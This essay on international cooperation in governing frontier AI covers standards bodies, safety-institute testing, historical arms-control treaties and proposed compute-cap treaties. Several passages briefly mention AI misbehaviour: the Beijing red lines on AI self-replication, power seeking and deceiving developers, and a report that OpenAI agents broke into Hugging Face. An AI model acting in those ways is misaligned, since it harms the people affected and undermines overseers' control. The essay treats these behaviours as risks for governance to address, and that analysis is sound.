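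The evidence of manipulation is better in telecommunications. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two meetings had been told to vote for a proposal from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Sheehan and Feldgoise also describe Chinese subsidies that pay companies for each proposal they submit, which has filled some committees with poor proposals. They consider the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are governments, much more vulnerable than ISO. Several American companies have stopped taking part in the union's standards work.

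Governments also take part in the committees that prepare national positions for SC 42. China's committee is part of a standards system that Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* describes as government-led, unlike the industry-led American and European systems. But the American committee's participants include the State Department and the National Security Agency as well as Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the committee's own page, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

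Cooperation on technical standards has continued despite American export controls and the war in Ukraine. In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. In 2024 China and Russia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, so Russian and American auditors can work from the same text.

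The experts probably get on well partly because they avoid the hardest questions. No country loses its lead by agreeing to a shared vocabulary or an audit procedure. If SC 42 proposed a threshold that would keep the best American or Chinese models off the market, governments would watch their experts' votes much more closely. Rival powers can therefore agree on standards even where they can't agree politically, but mainly on matters their governments don't think are worth a dispute. These standards may still become important if lawmakers adopt them, and the European Union already relies on standards to fill in the details of its AI law.

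### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments with their own AI testers announced a smaller group in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reported research commitments of more than $11 million, including a planned $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

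In December 2025 the group changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* described it as part of a wider American shift from governance to deregulation. The second explanation is more convincing because the American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier.

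Dropping the word may have been a small concession to keep the United States in the group. The American government, though hostile to UN bodies, hosted the network's meeting in San Diego that December. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, reported that the meeting reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing that reflected much of NIST's own work. It also promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026).

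The network's joint tests have mostly been about testing methods. In the first test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it stuck to the facts in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

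The nine members other than the United States joined an exercise on languages in 2025. They gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and checked the answers for five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and help with violent crime. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The testers also found that automated grading sometimes differed from human grading, so a country that relied on software could reach a different result from one that used people. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Because agent testing was so new, the participants concentrated on problems with the testing methods instead of comparing models.

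Neither China nor Russia belongs to the network. In 2024 it was unclear whom to invite from China, because several institutions did similar work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists five, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chinese institutions formed a joint association in February 2025 to represent them abroad, which removed much of that difficulty. The remaining obstacles are political. Members tested how models behave in Mandarin, one of the ten languages in the 2025 exercise, without the Chinese government's participation. Russia would bring less to the network because it has no frontier models to test.

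### Why tests are harder to share than definitions

The month the network launched, the United States created a separate domestic taskforce to test AI for risks to national security. This division of labour was sensible because such tests are risky to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions about the most difficult steps and the correct answers. Anyone who obtained it would have part of a manual and would know which steps American experts consider hardest. A realistic cyber test may include software flaws that nobody has fixed. A test also becomes unreliable if developers train on its questions, even by accident.

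Safety test results can differ even when both sides are honest. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Testers who allow one attempt will usually see it fail, while those who allow 20 have an 88% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If the first group worked in Beijing and the second in Washington, each might accuse the other of distorting the result. An agreement not to release models that can perform the task would have to specify the number of attempts, the time and tools allowed, and whether testers should switch off the safeguards.

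Each side may also suspect the other of using the test to learn about its models. The results would show a rival how to attack the model and provide material for distillation. A developer could protect itself by submitting a weaker version, but that would make the test pointless.

The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. Americans can download the best Chinese models, but the leading American companies do not offer theirs in China. The American institute therefore did not need China's consent when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It reported that they performed worse than American models, were easier to hijack and repeated more of the Chinese government's narratives. These were legitimate things to measure, but the report read partly as an argument for buying American, which gave Chinese developers little reason to volunteer for more tests.

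In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misalignment and made-up facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The exchange was limited to models already available to the public, and although the two companies compete fiercely, they answer to the same government and courts.

The United States and China, which plan to exchange testing practice, could start in a similar way with a model that both can download. Testers in each country would run the same harmless test on it and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause without letting the other side into a laboratory or revealing an unreleased model. The comparison would show whether the two sides meant the same thing by a test result, which they would need to know before relying on one in an agreement. It would not tell them whether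 either country's most advanced systems were safe.

### What could a rival learn about a dangerous discovery?

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could safely publish the details.

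The next discoveries were more sensitive. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The American standards for it use different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses.

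The United States shared more with at least one ally, briefing Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The companies' statement mentions no contact with China, Russia or any other foreign government.

The public warning was still useful to rivals. Chinese and Russian banks can read the American post-quantum standards and adopt them without trusting Washington. But both countries also use national algorithms, and it is unclear from the announcement whether these have the same weaknesses. Naming the affected algorithms would help Chinese and Russian defenders, but it would also show hostile codebreakers where to look, and sharing the method would give those codebreakers the attack.

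A rival might not believe a warning without proof. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about the July findings, points out that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. But if people still rely on the system, the same code can be used against them. Chinese officials could instead create a new test key and challenge the Americans to break it. Success would prove that the attack worked without showing how, though it would also suggest how much Chinese traffic American spies could read. And if the weakness only somewhat reduced the work an attack requires, the Americans might fail to break the key even though the weakness was real.

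The American government has mixed motives. Its spies benefit if rivals keep using weak cryptography, but American companies and citizens suffer if a rival finds the same weakness before they have replaced their own cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so secrecy may not protect the discovery for long. The two companies do not expect to finish replacing their own cryptography until the first half of 2027.

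It would therefore make sense to tell a rival which kinds of system to replace and how urgently, but to withhold the method. An early private message could also prevent panic. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. A foreign ministry with no explanation could easily have suspected something worse. Governments could handle a dangerous safety test result similarly, by warning that models of a certain kind can now help with an attack while keeping the test's questions and answers secret.

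### What scientists have agreed unofficially

Scientists can discuss some of these problems without committing their governments. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winners Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do these things. In Venice later that year, they called for international plans for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and to agree on verifiable red lines.

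More than 100 people from 11 countries attended a separate meeting in Singapore in April 2025. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and experts from American and Chinese safety institutes, who do not meet in the official network. The resulting Singapore Consensus set out priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after deployment. It also identified research that competitors could share out of self-interest, such as ways of measuring risk. It did not propose slowing AI development, which presumably made it easier for company researchers to support.

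Official documents suggest that such common ground extends beyond scientists who already worry about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found considerable overlap in concerns about the transparency and reliability of AI systems. But two governments that both favour reliability on paper can still disagree about how to test it.

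The Beijing red lines have the same weakness. The one on cyberattacks prohibits systems that could, on their own, cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Whether OpenAI's agents crossed that line when they broke into Hugging Face depends on what counts as serious. The scientists had not defined this or appointed anyone to decide.

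## How well have agreements between rival powers worked before?

Unlike the Beijing red lines, a treaty can define its terms and name someone to judge disputes, but it may still achieve very little. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the first systematic review of treaties' measured effects, and concluded that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

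Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier. The analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade, health and child labour, the team converted all the results to a common statistical scale.

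Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with success. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no clear difference. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them.

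This is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on frontier AI, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The common scale, a Z-statistic, measures how confident researchers can be that an effect exists rather than how large it is, so a trivial effect in a huge dataset can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Countries also choose which treaties to join. A pollution treaty looks more effective than it is if governments that were already cutting pollution sign it, and it may look useless if the worst polluters sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) accepts that this selection problem exists but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still change what they do. Selection also weakens the finding about enforcement, because governments accept penalties most readily when they already expect to comply.

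The review also excluded treaties between only two countries, so it doesn't cover the American-Russian nuclear agreements, which are probably the best precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing. The evidence on those agreements comes from individual cases.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered, on certain conditions, to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. The original proposal came from a State Department committee and its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country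 would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it much tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would have given up little until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process.

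Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any at the time. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. By then both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

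Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Better sequencing would therefore probably not have saved it. But a similar quarrel could arise over AI. The United States might demand to inspect Chinese data centres before it relaxed its chip controls, while China might demand that the controls be relaxed before it allowed inspections.

The American experts also mistakenly believed it was possible to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Negotiators who rely on an unproven AI safeguard could make the same kind of mistake. The more hopeful lesson is that influential Americans seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. But they did so within a year of Hiroshima, and historians know much less about what Soviet leaders were thinking.

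### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to limit other countries' nuclear weapons than their own. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. All other members agreed never to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992.

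The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little. They also cooperated outside the treaty. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa, which had not yet joined the treaty, and told the United States. Countries on both sides of the Cold War then pressed South Africa not to test, and no test took place.

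Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then wrote a protocol giving inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

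Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American protection gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. The treaty also did not stop the arms race between the nuclear powers, and the world had about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

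The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is now under strain. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In May 2026 the members' review conference ended without agreement because of a dispute over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The two previous conferences had also failed, each over a single regional dispute. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

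The United States and China could try something similar with AI, for example by jointly keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. But other countries would want something in return, as they did in 1968. The two powers could also go on racing each other.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, so the United States gave up little when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Britain and the Soviet Union signed too, and the convention took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

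The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the start. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, as part of a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

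Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old facilities in 1991. The United States had kept its promise for two decades, but he had no way to check.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheaters and might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Both objections were partly right. A plant that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, and its owners can remove the evidence quickly. In 2022 Russia used the treaty's complaint procedure to accuse the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

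### From SALT to New START

In May 1972, while American forces were still fighting Soviet-armed North Vietnam, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries put more of them on each missile.

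The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to share a motive to agree on the ABM Treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains that states negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage over a rival, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the treaty. A Chinese or American negotiator who seeks an advantage from an AI agreement may therefore still be negotiating in good faith.

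Later agreements required much more openness. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors checked the other's work. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged data on their forces every six months.

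Both Moscow and Washington damaged the arms control system. The Soviet Union built a large radar in Siberia that the ABM Treaty prohibited, and admitted it in 1989. The United States left that treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. From 2014 it accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and in 2019 it withdrew from that treaty too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that the United States often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. The five years between the first American accusation and the withdrawal support that complaint. But the INF Treaty had already removed thousands of missiles, so the delay doesn't show that the treaty was a mistake.

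New START declined in stages. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on talks about weapons the treaty did not cover. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and a year later suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process. Moscow said it would still respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld most of its own data, so each side again had to rely mainly on satellites and spies.

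New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but Trump turned him down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's end and said the United States wanted to be free to expand its deployed arsenal. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

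On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. In their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. As of early December there were no negotiations on a successor to New START.

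The American-Russian nuclear arms agreements lasted, with gaps, for more than 50 years. Each country could respond to cheating by building more weapons, though it could not punish the other as a court would. That threat worked best while their forces were roughly equal and other countries' arsenals hardly mattered. China's growing arsenal has made the United States less willing to accept limits that bind only itself and Russia, while China has long resisted joining because it has far fewer warheads. A US-China agreement on AI could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

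### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Its original signatories included the Soviet Union and the United States, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Every country has since ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to EIA's *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*.

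Cutting CFCs under the Montreal Protocol was unusually cheap. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same. The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by requiring members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, to stop selling to them. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

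There were still breaches. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the deadline to stop making CFCs. Other governments helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Monitoring stations in other countries had detected the gas, so scientists could discover the problem without inspecting Chinese factories.

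This case fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding that enforcement helps, but the trade penalties don't fully explain its success. Governments could credibly threaten penalties partly because few countries wanted to keep using CFCs once good substitutes were available.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

Most military activity doesn't release material that can be detected across a border, so checking compliance often requires inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals don't allow all the inspections needed to catch cheating, even though both would save the cost of an arms race, because inspectors also see things that would help their own side win a war. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without leaving the inspected country open to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

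Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. In either case the cheater loses R, its reward for keeping the agreement. Arming costs k, and success is worth G. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the state keeps the agreement if

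R × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

Suppose that R is 10, G is 40 and k is 2. If λ is 0.2, the agreement works as long as the detection rate, τ, is at least 0.5. If arming becomes slightly faster, so that λ is 0.25, τ must be at least 0.73. Now suppose that inspections with a detection rate above 0.6 would reveal so many weaknesses that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement. Both sides could then accept any rate between 0.5 and 0.6 for the slower technology, but no rate would be acceptable to both for the faster one.

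Governments could verify the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. Governments could not agree on similar limits for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Only close inspection would have revealed which kind a factory was making, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

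In Iraq, the trade-off between transparency and security contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that handled his personal security. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

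The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty found a way to check compliance without exposing too many military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also become more willing to accept inspections, because they decided that their generals were resisting them mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, often makes agreements like this possible.

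Coe and Vaynman's theory explains a lot, but not every failure. New START's inspections had worked for nine years before the pandemic, and Russia suspended the treaty during a war over Ukraine. Putin's stated reason does fit the theory, though. Ukrainian drones had attacked a Russian bomber base in December 2022, and he called it absurd for Western countries to help with such attacks and then ask to inspect the bases. This may have been partly a pretext, but an American general would probably have objected for the same reason.

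Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a country has complied. Both sides would have to trust that inspector, and Iraq's experience shows why they might not. Better satellites and other sensors would reduce the need for inspections. Agreements should also be easier between open societies, which leaves less reason for hope about Russia and China.

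### Where AI is different

The table compares frontier AI with four technologies that rival powers have agreed to limit.

| | Time needed to cheat | Civilian equivalent | Visible from outside? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Years | None | Yes | Limits lasted until the mid-1930s |
| Missiles in silos | Months or years | None for the silos | Yes, by satellite | Limits lasted, with gaps, until 2026 |
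| Biological weapons | Weeks or months | Vaccine plants | Hardly | Large secret Soviet programme |
| CFCs | Months | The product itself was civilian | Yes, in the air | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Frontier AI | Months | Often the same model | Data centres, but not what they run | No agreement |

AI's rapid development makes an agreement harder in two ways. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models. A country can also lose a small lead to a rival that cheats undetected for a few months (a high λ in Coe and Vaynman's terms), so monitoring has to be very good.

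**Dual use** is a more serious problem for AI than it was for aircraft. A bomber and an airliner look different once built, but the same AI model can write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a power station's network. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when military and civilian versions of a technology are difficult to tell apart and both are widely used. Frontier AI closely fits this description. A strict limit on it would also cost the civilian economy far more than a limit on battleships did.

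AI models are **software that anyone can copy**. When the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a missile, it was gone, but a government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. Sberbank's largest downloadable GigaChat model takes up about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single hard drive. Coe and Vaynman draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, where a ban on producing the material for bombs, which requires a few large plants, is easier to check than a ban on assembling them. An agreement on AI would probably also have to focus on production, and therefore on chips and data centres.

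Private ownership of AI need not prevent international control. Private companies made most CFCs, and governments controlled these chemicals through national laws. Zaidi and Dafoe do list private ownership as a major difference between AI and early nuclear technology, which governments owned and paid for. But it might even help, because Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian companies to reveal fewer military secrets. This advantage is shrinking, since a foreign inspector at a leading American laboratory could now learn a great deal that the Pentagon would want to keep secret. The American armed forces use commercial models to choose targets, and AI companies are discovering weaknesses in the world's cryptography.

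Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it gives up little by accepting a cap. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. If they are right, governments will find a limit on AI harder to accept than one on warheads, however well they can verify compliance.

The ozone negotiators also had an easier task because other chemicals could replace the ones that damaged the ozone layer, so people could keep their refrigerators. No one has yet found a substitute for frontier AI that offers most of the benefits without the risks. If safety researchers learned to build models that were nearly as useful and much easier to control, governments would have less to give up, so an AI agreement would start to resemble the Montreal Protocol more than the Baruch Plan.

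## What would a frontier AI treaty require, and could compliance be checked?

Governments have written one binding treaty specifically about AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but it does little about frontier models. It opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights, and consider banning some uses.

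The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, so a company could train and test a dangerous model for months before the convention applied. For private companies, each country can either impose the duties or take other appropriate measures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Norway will impose the duties on companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely on its existing AI Act, so the convention adds little for companies there.

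Under the convention, each country supervises its own use of AI and reports to a conference of the members, which can make recommendations. The convention does not provide for international inspectors or penalties.

By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU completed its ratification on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention will take effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member countries.

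The United States signed the AI convention on the first day, under President Biden. The Trump administration is hostile to international bodies on AI, so it is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the convention. Russia took no part in the negotiations because the Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). Russia and China could join only once the convention was in force, and only if every party agreed to invite them, so Ukraine could keep Russia out if it ratifies.

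### Proposals to limit training compute

Most treaty proposals for frontier AI would limit training compute, because a developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Some laws already use this measure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law for frontier developers starts at 10²⁶. These laws mostly require developers to test and report, while a treaty might forbid training runs above its limit.

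Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight later proposals and found that only four gave a numerical limit. Those limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The strictest proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while the two most permissive would ban them only above 10²⁷ but require licences from 10²⁵.

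The strictest and most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a complete treaty text of 15 articles by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian organisation whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or let anyone else develop it on their territory.

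Article III would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement from day to day. Under Article IV, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit would prohibit training a new model with that much compute.

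Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, members would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. The technical body would coordinate tracking of new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Apart from these restrictions, companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

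Articles VIII and IX would restrict research that could make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers. Under Article X, members could request inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to open a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

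If diplomacy and sanctions failed, Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a country that was developing superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but Article XV would require it to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that year. Other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

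Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a hotline and confidential reports about the most dangerous systems. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would be one such step.

### Agencies, red lines and conditional treaties

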